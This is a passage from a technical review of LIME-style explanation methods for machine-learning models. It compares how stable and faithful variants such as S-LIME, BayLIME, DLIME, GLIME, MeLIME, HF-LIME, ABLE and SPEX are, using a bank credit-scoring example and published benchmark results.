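Here wⱼᵣ is the weight of feature j in run r, and w̄ⱼ is its average over the runs. The result is 0.02 for debt and 0.026 for income. Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, combine all the features into a single score:

stability = 1 − (1/R) Σᵣ ‖wᵣ − w̄‖ / ‖w̄‖

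The double bars denote the length of a list of weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The three runs score 0.79, where 1 would mean identical weights.

The usual measure of overlap between two sets of top-ranked features, A and B, is the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. Runs A and B score 1, while run C scores ⅓ with each of them, so the average over the three pairs is 0.56. The index does not reflect the swapped order in run B. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) instead averages the Spearman rank correlation over all pairs of runs, which is 0.67 here for the absolute weights.

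Measuring both the overlap in selected features and the spread of their coefficients is worthwhile, because repeated runs can select the same features with very different coefficients. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) uses the Variables Stability Index (VSI) for the selected features and the Coefficients Stability Index for their coefficients.

A few reruns are often enough to estimate how stable LIME's explanations are. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), the stability estimates for LIME changed little with the number of runs, although five runs seemed to exaggerate the distance between features on one dataset. Ten reruns at the default settings take 50,000 model calls. The bank can get a rough estimate without further calls by resampling its 5,000 scored samples with replacement and refitting the surrogate each time.

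For two similar queries x and x′, the relative change in the explanation is

change = ‖w̄(x) − w̄(x′)‖ / ‖w̄(x)‖

where each w̄ is an average over several reruns. Comparing single runs would mix the change between queries with random variation. To find out whether a boundary caused the change, the bank can repeat the comparison with the ranges turned off. If the change persists, it can compare how the network's scores respond when it alters the same feature for both applicants.

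### Evidence from the LEAF study

Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, introduced LEAF, a toolkit for evaluating local linear explanations. One of its metrics, *reiteration similarity*, is the average Jaccard index over pairs of reruns. They tested LIME on four datasets: drug consumption (10 features), heart risk (15), breast cancer (30) and arrhythmia (279). For each dataset, they trained six types of model and explained 100 queries per model 50 times each, with 5,000 samples per explanation. They did this with both four-feature and eight-feature explanations, producing 240,000 LIME explanations.

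Neural networks and support vector machines had the least stable explanations. On the drug data, LIME was highly stable only for linear and logistic models, especially when the explanations were longer. This fits the formula for the standard error, since a linear surrogate makes smaller errors on a model that is nearly linear. In a test on 500 heart-risk records, similarity tended to fall as the neural networks grew, though not steadily. It was about the same for records the network had classified correctly and incorrectly.

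Longer explanations have an advantage partly because larger sets of features overlap more by chance. Two random sets of four features out of ten have an average Jaccard index of 0.27, compared with 0.67 for sets of eight. With 279 features, random sets of four almost never overlap. A similarity of 0.7 would therefore be barely better than chance for explanations using eight of the ten drug features, but excellent for those using four of the 279 arrhythmia features.

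SHAP gave the same explanation every time on the drug data because, with ten features, it can evaluate every combination of them. With more features, it samples combinations, and its explanations also become unstable. Amparore and colleagues conclude that SHAP is not generally more stable than LIME.

### S-LIME: testing whether there are enough samples

Zhou and colleagues' S-LIME (not to be confused with Gaudel and colleagues' s-LIME, which shrinks the perturbations) increases the number of samples until the order of the features is reliable:

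1. Draw an initial set of samples, such as 1,000, and start selecting features with Lasso.
2. At each step, find the two candidates most correlated with what the surrogate has not yet explained.
3. Test whether a fresh set of samples would put them in the same order.
4. If the test is inconclusive, calculate how many samples it would need, draw them and start again.
5. Stop when all the features are in place or the number of samples reaches a fixed limit.

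The selection is reliable at level α if

ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > Z_α · √(2v/n)

Here ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ are the two candidates' estimated correlations, v/n is the variance of their difference, and Z_α is a cut-off from the normal distribution, 1.645 for α = 5%. The factor of 2 accounts for random error in both the current run and the imagined new run. If the test has p-value p, the next number of samples is n′ = n·(Z_α / Z_p)².

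The same arithmetic applies to the bank's two coefficients. With 1,000 samples and an observed gap of 0.02, the difference between two runs' gaps has a standard error of 0.028 × √2 = 0.04. The observed gap is half of that, so Z_p = 0.5 and S-LIME would require 1,000 × (1.645 / 0.5)² ≈ 10,800 samples. With that many samples, the coefficients would actually swap order in about 1% of runs.

Zhou and colleagues compared LIME with S-LIME on 50 queries from each of two datasets, with 20 reruns per query. The sepsis model was a recurrent neural network with 600 inputs (25 measurements at 24 points in time). The table gives average Jaccard indices:

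| Features compared | Breast cancer, LIME | Breast cancer, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Top 4 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Top 5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

On the sepsis data, two runs of LIME typically shared only two or three of their top five features. S-LIME was far more stable, but it could use up to 10,000 samples for breast cancer and 100,000 for sepsis, while LIME had only 1,000. The comparison doesn't include LIME with the larger sample sizes, so the gain may come from the extra samples rather than from S-LIME's statistical test. The test itself saves model calls on queries where the order of the features is already clear.

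The limit is necessary because if two features have equal effects, their order will remain random no matter how many samples are drawn, and it is more accurate to report them as tied. The bank could do the same whenever the gap between two weights is smaller than about twice its standard error. BayesLIME, described in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026), helps by giving each weight a credible interval, a range that probably contains its value.

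Widening the kernel, as in *OptiLIME* (2020), also steadies the weights. But it changes the quantity LIME estimates, whereas taking more samples makes the estimate of the same quantity more precise.

### BayLIME: adding prior knowledge

When model calls are expensive, information from elsewhere can replace some of the samples. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, combine LIME's estimate with a prior, a value for each weight chosen before sampling. For a single feature on a standard scale, with equal sample weights w, the result is

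weight = [λ / (λ + αwn)] · prior + [αwn / (λ + αwn)] · LIME's estimate

λ measures confidence in the prior, as if the prior came from λ earlier samples, and α is the precision of the new samples. The prior matters less as n grows.

Suppose the prior gets half the weight and has the correct gap of 0.02 between debt and missed payments. The average gap stays at 0.02, but only half of LIME's random error remains, so the order swaps in 8% of runs instead of 24%. Quadrupling the samples would give the same gain, but the prior needs no extra model calls for this query. A prior of zero for both features would not make the order more stable, because it would halve the gap along with the error. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, BayLIME without an informative prior was no more consistent than LIME.

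In a test of LIME and BayLIME, each house-price prediction was explained 200 times, and agreement between the resulting feature rankings was measured with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). LIME's agreement was very low with fewer than about 200 samples and rose quickly with more. BayLIME was more consistent when its priors came from LIME explanations of similar houses, especially when those priors had a large weight. The number of samples matters most for slow models. With the image classifier Inception V3, a 20-second limit allowed only about 100 samples, and three runs of LIME gave noticeably different explanations.

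BayLIME can also improve faithfulness if the prior contains useful information. Zhao and colleagues tested it on two traffic-sign classifiers with a hidden backdoor, which a small trigger image activates to cause a particular error. The prior came from a backdoor detector whose guesses overlapped the real trigger by only 0 and 0.15 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. LIME scored 0.39 and 0.60, and BayLIME 0.41 and 0.64.

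A bad prior can make explanations worse without making them less stable. If the bank's prior puts missed payments ahead of debt by 0.06, the combined gap averages −0.02 and missed payments come first in 92% of runs. This order is wrong, but it is as stable as the order with the good prior. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior can make explanations "consistently and robustly bad".

### DLIME and collective LIME: using fixed data

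*DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) removes the random sampling, so the same query always gives the same result. It groups the training records into clusters by repeatedly merging the most similar groups. For each query, it finds the cluster containing the nearest training record and fits a linear model to the black-box model's outputs for all the records in that cluster.

They ran both methods ten times on one query for each combination of three medical datasets and two types of model. LIME's average Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index) was 9% to 18% for random forests and 39% to 58% for neural networks. DLIME's was zero, which its design guarantees, so this result doesn't measure the quality of the explanations.

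DLIME needs few model calls, because it can score the training records once and reuse the scores for every query. Using real records also avoids implausible combinations of values. However, DLIME's neighbourhoods are wide. All three datasets had only two clusters, so DLIME fitted each explanation to a large part of the data. The hepatitis data had 80 usable records, about 64 of them for training, which leaves an average of 32 per cluster to fit about 20 features. Real records also keep the correlations that LIME's independent sampling removes, and closely related features such as debt and monthly repayments are hard to separate in a linear fit.

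DLIME doesn't guarantee stability between similar queries either. Two nearly identical applicants may get quite different explanations if their nearest records are in different clusters, just as they can if they fall on either side of a range boundary.

*Collective LIME* (Romero Morales, 2025) addresses changes in explanations between similar queries. The method minimises the total error of the surrogates for a collection of queries, and can restrict them all to one shared set of features. Under some technical conditions, the weights change continuously from one query to the next if the kernel does. This continuity comes from using a smooth kernel and the same data for every query, and doesn't depend on fitting the queries together. Without shared constraints, minimising the total error is the same as minimising each surrogate's error separately.

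The shared feature set links the explanations. It prevents features from appearing and disappearing between applicants, but it can leave out a feature that matters to only a few of them. Romero Morales tested the method on random forests by plotting the total error against the number of features allowed. The plot shows how much error a short shared list adds, but not how much more stable it makes the explanations.

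### GLIME: moving the kernel into the sampling

With a narrow kernel, most of LIME's samples get almost no weight. Tan, Tian and Li, in *GLIME* (2023), draw samples in proportion to the weight they would have received. If P(z) is LIME's probability of drawing sample z and π(z) is its kernel weight, the new probability is

P̃(z) = π(z)·P(z) / Σₜ π(t)·P(t)

where the sum runs over all possible samples t. Every sample then counts equally in the fit. With unlimited samples, and the ridge penalty rescaled to match, the result is the same as LIME's.

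In the earlier case of ten features in quartiles and a kernel width of 0.48, LIME's 5,000 samples had a total weight of only 0.08. By the same principle, the bank could keep each feature in the query's range with probability 75%, and each of the 5,000 samples would have weight 1. At the default width, the probability would be 27% instead of LIME's 25%, so the change would make hardly any difference.

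Tan and colleagues tested their method, GLIME, on 100 images, comparing the top 20 patches across ten random seeds. At a width of 0.25, LIME's average Jaccard index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples. Two versions of GLIME were stable with 200 to 400 samples. GLIME-Binomial hides whole patches, as LIME does, and GLIME-Gauss adds random noise to the image.

Tan and colleagues used a kernel that was in effect far narrower than the LIME package's, so these results don't describe the package at its default settings. Both versions set the kernel width to 0.25, but Tan and colleagues use the number of hidden patches as the squared distance, while the package uses cosine distance. An image with 10 of its 20 patches hidden gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰ in their version and about 0.5 in the package.

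The width of 0.25 also makes GLIME-Binomial's stability hard to interpret. The method hides each patch with probability 1 / (1 + e^(1/σ²)), by the paper's formula, which is about one in nine million at this width. If the code follows the formula, nearly all the samples are copies of the original image, and a surrogate can't learn from those copies which patches matter. The results are more informative at larger widths such as 0.5, where the method hides about 2% of the patches and still needed fewer samples than LIME for the same stability.

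Tan and colleagues also prove upper bounds on the number of samples needed for a stable result. For d patches, LIME's bound contains a factor of 2^(4d) that GLIME-Binomial's doesn't. But LIME may need far fewer samples than this bound. In *What does LIME really see in images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) prove a bound that grows only as d⁷ for the image version without the ridge penalty, so the exponential factor isn't inherent in LIME's sampling.

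GLIME's samples depend on the kernel width, so the bank can't reuse one set of model outputs to compare many widths, as it can with LIME.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons confirm that the repairs reduce variation between reruns. In *ITL-LIME* (2025), the Jaccard index for one neural network was 0.79 for LIME and 0.97 for S-LIME. For one support vector machine, it was 0.87 for LIME, 0.99 for S-LIME and 1.00 for BayLIME. DLIME and the paper's own method, which both use real records, scored 1.00 throughout. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* notes that methods that still sample at random reduce the instability but don't eliminate it.

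LIME's stability still depends heavily on the model and the data. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) used LIME on models that predict the course of business processes. LIME's VSI tended to fall as the recorded event sequences got longer, with a correlation of −0.66 for a neural network and only −0.16 for XGBoost. In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026), random forests had higher stability scores than three other tree-based models. On the German credit data, for example, they scored 0.79, while the others scored 0.64 to 0.71.

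More realistic samples can make explanations less stable. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) compared ordinary LIME with two variants that fill hidden patches with plausible image content. Over ten reruns on each of 100 images, Kendall's W was 0.89 for LIME and 0.85 and 0.72 for the variants. This may be because the content of a filled patch depends on which of its neighbours are also hidden. A linear surrogate can't fit the interactions this adds, so its errors increase and the explanations vary more between runs.

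### Why a stable explanation can still be wrong

The simplest way to make LIME repeatable is to fix the seed of its random number generator. Every rerun then uses the same samples and returns the same weights, but those weights contain as much random error as before. Global feature weights are also stable by design, whether or not they are correct.

Zhou and colleagues tested S-LIME on a formula with known slopes, y = 10·sin(π·x1·x2) + 20·(x3 − 0.05)² + 5.2·x4 + 5·x5, at the point (0.51, 0.49, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). All 20 runs selected the features in the same order, while LIME sometimes confused x1 with x2 and x4 with x5. The paper gives the correct order as x3, x1, x2, x4, x5. But the slope at that point is 10.9 for x1 and 11.3 for x2, so x2 should come before x1 if the features are ranked by local slope. The perfect Jaccard scores can't reveal this error because they only compare the runs with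 each other.

A method can even be more stable and fit the model less well. For one record in the drug data, Amparore and colleagues found that SHAP gave the same four features in all 50 runs while LIME's varied. Yet LIME's surrogate scored 0.76 for fit around the record and SHAP's only 0.38. (This score favours LIME, which fits its surrogate to samples of the same kind.)

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested LIME on 12 combinations of model and dataset. In six of them, LIME selected the same top features in every run. But on a faithfulness test that replaces features with their averages, LIME's mean score for deep neural networks was 0.28, the lowest of four methods, while SHAP scored 0.63. The study also ran a version of LIME with sampling and repairs suited to network traffic. In the same six cases, this version's average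 overlap between runs was only 0.58, so the original stability depended on how LIME had generated its samples.

Instability is still a warning, because if two runs give clearly different weights for the same quantity, at least one of them must be inaccurate. Over many runs, the average squared error of a weight has two parts:

mean squared error = (average weight − true weight)² + SE²

Stability measures capture only the second part. Suppose the true effect of debt near the refused applicant is −0.10 and the global weight is −0.06, which is wrong by 0.04 every time. If LIME's weights average −0.10 with a standard error of 0.02, they are typically wrong by only 0.02, so they are more accurate even though they vary. But if a wide kernel pulls LIME's average to −0.05, the typical error rises to 0.054, and unlimited samples would reduce it only to 0.05.

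## When a linear surrogate misses what the model does

Drawing more samples makes LIME's weights more stable, but the linear fit can remain poor however many samples are drawn, for three reasons. The black-box model may be curved, stepped or driven by interactions near the query. LIME's independent sampling may create impossible inputs, and the model's outputs for them may distort the weights. The interpretable features may also be unable to represent what the model uses.

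### Curves, steps and interactions

Suppose the bank's network gives its highest scores to applicants with a moderate debt, and one applicant owes $20,000, exactly at the peak. With the ranges turned off and the other features held fixed, a straight line does this:

| Debt | Network's score | Best straight line | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.62 | 0.66 | −0.04 |
| $15,000 | 0.68 | 0.66 | +0.02 |
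| $20,000 | 0.70 | 0.66 | +0.04 |
| $25,000 | 0.68 | 0.66 | +0.02 |
| $30,000 | 0.62 | 0.66 | −0.04 |

LIME's fitted line is flat at the peak, so debt gets a weight of zero and R² is zero. The model's slope there is zero, but a user would conclude that debt doesn't matter, when a large change in either direction lowers the score. A global measure such as sensitivity, which averages absolute changes, would show that debt matters.

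The errors are negative at both ends and positive in the middle, and this pattern would remain with 5,000 samples, so plotting the errors against each feature is an easy way to spot curvature. Halving the width of the neighbourhood cuts the errors to a quarter but leaves R² at zero, because the scores also vary less. Studies that measure fit by the size of the errors can therefore reach different conclusions from studies that use R² about whether a fix has worked.

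Models built from decision trees have steps in their output. If the score drops from 0.8 to 0.4 when debt passes $20,000, and the samples lie evenly on both sides of the step, the best-fitting line has an R² of 0.75 however wide the sampled range is. But its slope, which is the feature's weight, is −0.3 per $10,000 when the samples lie within $10,000 of the step, and −0.3 per $1,000 when they lie within $1,000. R² stays the same even though the weight is ten times larger. A plot of the errors reveals the problem because they change sign abruptly at the step.

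*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates interactions with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that weight each word separately assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails" and miss the double negative. Suppose a model scores the full sentence 0.9, the version without "never" 0.1, the version without "fails" 0.2, and the version without either 0.6. A linear surrogate fitted to these four texts with equal weights gives +0.20 to "never" and +0.10 to "fails", and its R² is only 0.12. Deleting "never" from the full sentence lowers the model's score by 0.8, while the surrogate predicts a drop of 0.20.

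Adding one term for the pair makes the fit exact. The weights become −0.4 for "never", −0.5 for "fails" and +1.2 for both together, which matches how most readers would describe the sentence.

### Impossible inputs

A hospital's risk model might use a patient's sex and whether the patient is pregnant. LIME draws the two features independently, so if half the patients are men, about half of the pregnant patients it generates are male. The default kernel hardly reduces the weight of these male pregnant samples.

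Suppose pregnancy raises a woman's predicted risk by 0.10. The training data contains no pregnant men, so the model's output for one is arbitrary, and pregnancy might lower a man's predicted risk by 0.30. LIME's weight for pregnancy would then be roughly the average of the two effects, −0.10, which has the wrong sign for a pregnant woman. Drawing more samples would not correct the sign, because they would also include pregnant men.

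Leaving out the samples of pregnant men changes the weight to +0.10. A shift like this is the main sign of the problem, and users can look for it by refitting the surrogate on only the samples that resemble real records. R² is a poor guide here because, if few patients are pregnant, the impossible samples are also few, and the surrogate can still fit well overall.

### Features that cannot express the answer

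LIME's presence-or-absence features can't represent a sepia tone that covers a whole picture, or the effect of a word that a text doesn't contain. The tabular version has a similar but less obvious limitation, because it groups together all the ranges that don't contain the applicant's value. Suppose the network's score depends only on debt, and is 0.72, 0.66, 0.54 or 0.48 according to the debt range. For an applicant in the third range, LIME's feature is 1 for that range and 0 for the other three. With equal sample weights, the surrogate outputs 0.54 for the third range and 0.62 for all the others, and its R² is 0.13.

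No surrogate, however flexible, could do better with this feature, because the feature is 0 both for debts that score 0.72 and for debts that score 0.48. Using one feature per range would raise R² to 1. To test for this problem, the user can generate many inputs that share the same row of zeros and ones. If the model's outputs for them differ widely, the user needs different features.

### Sampling near the real data

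*MeLIME* (Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues, 2020) keeps the samples close to the model's training data. For tabular data, it repeatedly picks a training record within a chosen distance of the query and adds a little random noise to it. For text, it replaces a word with a related one instead of deleting it. It keeps drawing samples until the weights and the surrogate's error stabilize.

In one test, a neural network takes the coordinates (x1, x2) of a point on a spiral and predicts the spiral's length up to that point. At (0, 8) the spiral runs almost horizontally, so the length should depend mainly on x1 and should grow as x1 falls. MeLIME's explanation reflected this. LIME gave high importance to x2 because it had sampled points off the spiral, where the network had no training data.

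LIME's answer may still be right about the network. One turn earlier, the spiral crosses the same vertical line at an x2 of about 1.6, where its length is about 2 instead of 32. If the training data include that turn, the network's output has to rise steeply with x2 somewhere between the two turns. This could matter to a developer worried about strange inputs, but not to someone who wants to know how the network treats points on the spiral.

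The spiral is a small test of faithfulness because the right answer for real points is known. Botari and colleagues also measured fit for one iris flower, where LIME's surrogate differed from a random forest by about 0.12 and MeLIME's by at most 0.04. Each result comes from a single case. MeLIME's text version also doesn't guarantee realistic samples. It changed "elegant technology for the masses" to "elegant technology for wonderful masses".

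MeLIME can keep the linear surrogate, so its explanations are no harder to read. But it needs training data and, like DLIME, makes it hard to separate the effects of closely related features such as debt and monthly repayments.

### Surrogates that bend

HF-LIME changes both the samples and the surrogate. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, draw samples directly from a ball around the query, so none are wasted on distant points. Their surrogate adds up hinge functions such as max(0, debt − $20,000), which is zero up to $20,000 and rises linearly above that. Hinges let the slope change at certain values, and products of hinges can represent interactions.

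The test covered five datasets, three types of model and six kernel widths. For each query, Shrestha and colleagues generated 50,000 samples and measured the root-mean-square difference between the surrogate's outputs and the model's. On average, HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's. LEMON, an earlier method that uses the same ball sampling with a linear surrogate, had an error 47% lower than LIME's. HF-LIME's error was 32% lower than LEMON's, so the sampling and the change of surrogate both helped, but the sampling helped more.

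At LIME's default width, the benefit of the hinges depended on the type of model:

| Dataset | Random forest: LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME | Neural network: LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.376 | 0.124 | 0.065 | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| Diabetes | 0.247 | 0.100 | 0.062 | 0.242 | 0.145 | 0.139 |
| Breast cancer | 0.367 | 0.065 | 0.040 | 0.985 | 0.228 | 0.287 |
| Credit | 0.320 | 0.145 | 0.090 | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.308 |
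| Liver disease | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.471 | 0.297 | 0.269 |

Replacing LEMON's straight line with hinges cut the error by 27% to 48% for the random forests, but by only about 4% on average for the neural networks, and it made the breast cancer result worse. LIME's errors look too high to take at face value. They reached 0.985, but the outputs are probabilities, so even a surrogate that always returned 0.5 could not have an error above 0.5. The test samples were probably very different from the ones LIME had used for fitting.

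The study measured only fit, and its method of calculating feature weights is a concern. Shrestha and colleagues add up the coefficients of all the hinges that involve a feature. Suppose the bank's score falls by 0.02 for every extra $1,000 of debt. If the surrogate represents this line with two hinges that meet at $20,000, their coefficients are −0.02 and +0.02, which add up to zero. Debt then gets a weight of zero in the explanation, even though the surrogate fits perfectly. A user would do better to read off the slope at the query and check how far from the query it changes, though this takes more work than reading one number per feature.

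Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use a neural decision tree as the surrogate. Their method first fits an ordinary decision tree to the perturbed samples, then converts it into a small neural network with the same splits, softens the splits into gradual transitions, and adjusts them to match the black-box model more closely. They explained a neural network with four hidden layers on eight datasets and compared their surrogate with a linear one, an ordinary tree and several published variants of LIME. The table gives R², including the results for MeLIME and for GLIME, which moves the kernel into the sampling:

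| Dataset | LIME | MeLIME | GLIME | Ordinary tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Forest cover | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| California housing | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
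| Ames housing | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Mean | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The neural decision tree did better than plain LIME on seven datasets, by a very large margin on California housing. LIME did better on Ames housing, which has 80 features, perhaps because the network there adds up many small effects, which suits a linear formula better than a tree. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also tested deeper black-box networks, and the linear surrogate's R² often fell below 0.2 when the network had three or more hidden layers.

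These scores may overstate how closely the more flexible surrogates match the model. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's definition of fit doesn't require testing on new samples, and a flexible surrogate can match the samples it learned from without matching the model elsewhere.

They measured stability and fit, but not faithfulness. On the digits data, stability fell from 0.98 for LIME to 0.82. They suggest that more variation between runs could raise the chance of finding the most faithful explanation, but a user who sees several different explanations cannot tell which is the most faithful.

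They also argue that their surrogate stays readable because a user can follow the path from the root of the tree to a leaf. This is only approximately true with softened splits. An ordinary split returns −1 or +1, but the softened version in their experiments returns 0.46 for a value 0.5 above the threshold, so the query partly follows both branches and the output mixes several leaves.

### Pairs on either side of the boundary

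Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, keep the surrogate simple and choose the samples more carefully. Like Laugel and colleagues, they sample near the model's decision boundary. Their method has three steps:

1. Draw 150 points very close to the query.
2. For each point, search for the smallest change that flips the model's prediction, then for the smallest change that flips it back. This gives two points just on either side of the boundary.
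3. Fit a logistic regression that separates the two classes among these pairs.

Across six datasets and three types of neural network, ABLE's average R² was 0.906, against 0.502 for both LIME and GLIME. The best of four versions of ABLE beat all other methods in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset and network. For one network trained on forest cover data, LIME scored 0.026 and ABLE 0.972. When Khadka and colleagues changed the query slightly, the overlap between the top five features was 0.915 for ABLE and 0.878 for LIME. They did not test whether the weights were faithful.

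The comparison of fit is uneven because each method is scored on its own samples, as in Gaudel and colleagues' test of s-LIME. ABLE's neighbourhood has a radius of only 0.2 standard deviations, while LIME was fitted over a much larger region.

ABLE still returns one weight per feature but, as with Laugel and colleagues' method, the weights describe the nearest part of the decision boundary rather than the query's own position. Their signs and relative sizes are more useful than their absolute sizes, which are hard to interpret. If a straight line separates all the pairs, an unpenalised logistic regression can always improve its fit by making every coefficient larger, so the absolute sizes depend on the penalty rather than on the model.

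Three of the four versions, including the best one, need the network's gradients, so they don't work on a true black box. The fourth needs only outputs and averaged 0.831. Impossible inputs can also appear again, because Khadka and colleagues turn categories into numbers before searching for the boundary. In the credit and mushroom datasets, which consist entirely of categories, a pair may therefore lie between two categories, where no real record can exist.

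### Deletions from a language model's input

The same approach can show which parts of a prompt a language model relied on. The features are words, sentences or documents, and the output is how likely the model is to repeat its original answer when some of them are missing. *TracLLM* (2025) describes one such method, ContextCite, as LIME with equal weights for all samples. It reports that this approach was not the best at tracing answers to passages in long inputs.

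Some of the curvature comes from the probability scale and is easy to remove. Suppose two passages each add 2 to the log odds of an answer. The first raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, and the second raises it only to 0.98. The effects add up in log odds, but on the probability scale they look like an interaction. For this reason, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) fits its linear surrogate to log odds. The only drawback is that users can no longer read the weights as probabilities.

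Real interactions remain, and Kang and colleagues measured how much they matter. They used film reviews scored by a small sentiment classifier, and questions from DROP and HotpotQA answered by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic on a passage, and HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles. The researchers deleted random sets of words or sentences by replacing them with a placeholder, and measured R² on 10,000 new random deletions per text.

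They compared LIME with SHAP, with Banzhaf values (here, a linear surrogate fitted with all samples weighted equally), with a surrogate that also includes every pair of features, and with their own method, SPEX, which searches for a small number of important interactions of any size:

| Task and length of input | LIME | Banzhaf | SHAP | All pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
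| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.67 | 0.68 | −0.25 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 | – | 0.71 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.46 | 0.48 | −0.23 | – | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 | – | 0.63 |

LIME's score of 0.38 on the short HotpotQA inputs is about as high as a linear formula can reach on them. Too few samples can't explain the score, because an input of 11 sentences has only 2,048 possible sets of deletions and Kang and colleagues drew about 16,000 samples. LIME's kernel doesn't explain it either. The kernel gives more weight to texts close to the original, while the test weights all deletions equally, but the Banzhaf surrogate uses the same weighting as the test and scored no higher.

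Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found the same limit when they added samples. The linear surrogate's fit levelled off, while a surrogate that first used decision trees to learn the interactions between features kept improving.

Random deletion, however, removes about half of the text, and readers rarely care how a model handles a passage with that much missing. The test doesn't measure how well a linear surrogate fits when only a few words are gone, and the fit might be much better then. Kang and colleagues also ran a deletion test of faithfulness, in which each method chose the features whose removal should change the output most. On long inputs, removing the features SPEX chose changed the output more than removing those chosen by methods with one weight per feature.

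A similar result holds when the surrogate's inputs are training tasks rather than words. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* compares surrogates' estimates with the measured effect of leaving out one task at a time.

 In this 2026 paper, surrogates that allow for interactions correlated 25% more strongly with those effects than linear surrogates did.

Interactions make explanations much longer. For reviews of 8 to 15 words, SPEX needed an average of 370 terms to reach its perfect fit. In another example, GPT-4o mini got an altered version of the trolley problem wrong 92.1% of the time, and one of the main terms in the explanation was the joint effect of both occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever". Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are "more difficult to parse" than single weights.

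### Showing a poor fit to the user

Defenders of LIME can reply that a poor fit is useful, because a user who sees a low R² learns that no short list of weights describes the model near this query. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed such a warning in 2016.

Porcari, Breschi and Formentin, in *AutoLIME and PWA-LIME*, use the mismatch to learn about the model's shape. They fit two linear formulas to the same region, one with equal weights and one that favours samples near the centre. If the slopes agree but the heights differ, the centre may be at a peak or a trough. If the slopes differ, the curve may bend in opposite directions on either side of the centre. For the applicant at the peak, the equal-weight line is flat at 0.66, and a line fitted closer to the query is flat at nearly 0.70. This difference in height shows the peak, which the zero slope alone does not. They demonstrated the method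 on a neural network with three inputs that predicts the motion of a rotating disk, and plots like theirs are harder to read with dozens of features.

A user learns much less from R² alone. A low value could come from a peak, from impossible samples such as pregnant men, or from badly chosen ranges, and each needs a different remedy. R² can also be low when the errors are small. The line at the peak has an R² of zero but is never wrong by more than 0.04. A high R² doesn't rule out a serious fault, because the weights can be unfaithful even when the line fits well.

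Warnings may also be too common to help. In Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's tests, the linear surrogate's average R² was below 0.6 on six of the eight datasets. A user who saw warnings on most explanations would soon ignore the warnings or stop using LIME.

A bank must still give a refused applicant reasons when the linear surrogate fits poorly. Instead of using the surrogate, it can change one feature at a time, which takes one call to the network per change and gives the exact effect of that change on the output. The same method works for prompts, by deleting one part at a time. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few calls are enough to approximate the effects of all these single deletions. Single changes don't show what happens when two features change together, so the bank should also test combinations of changes that the applicant could realistically make.
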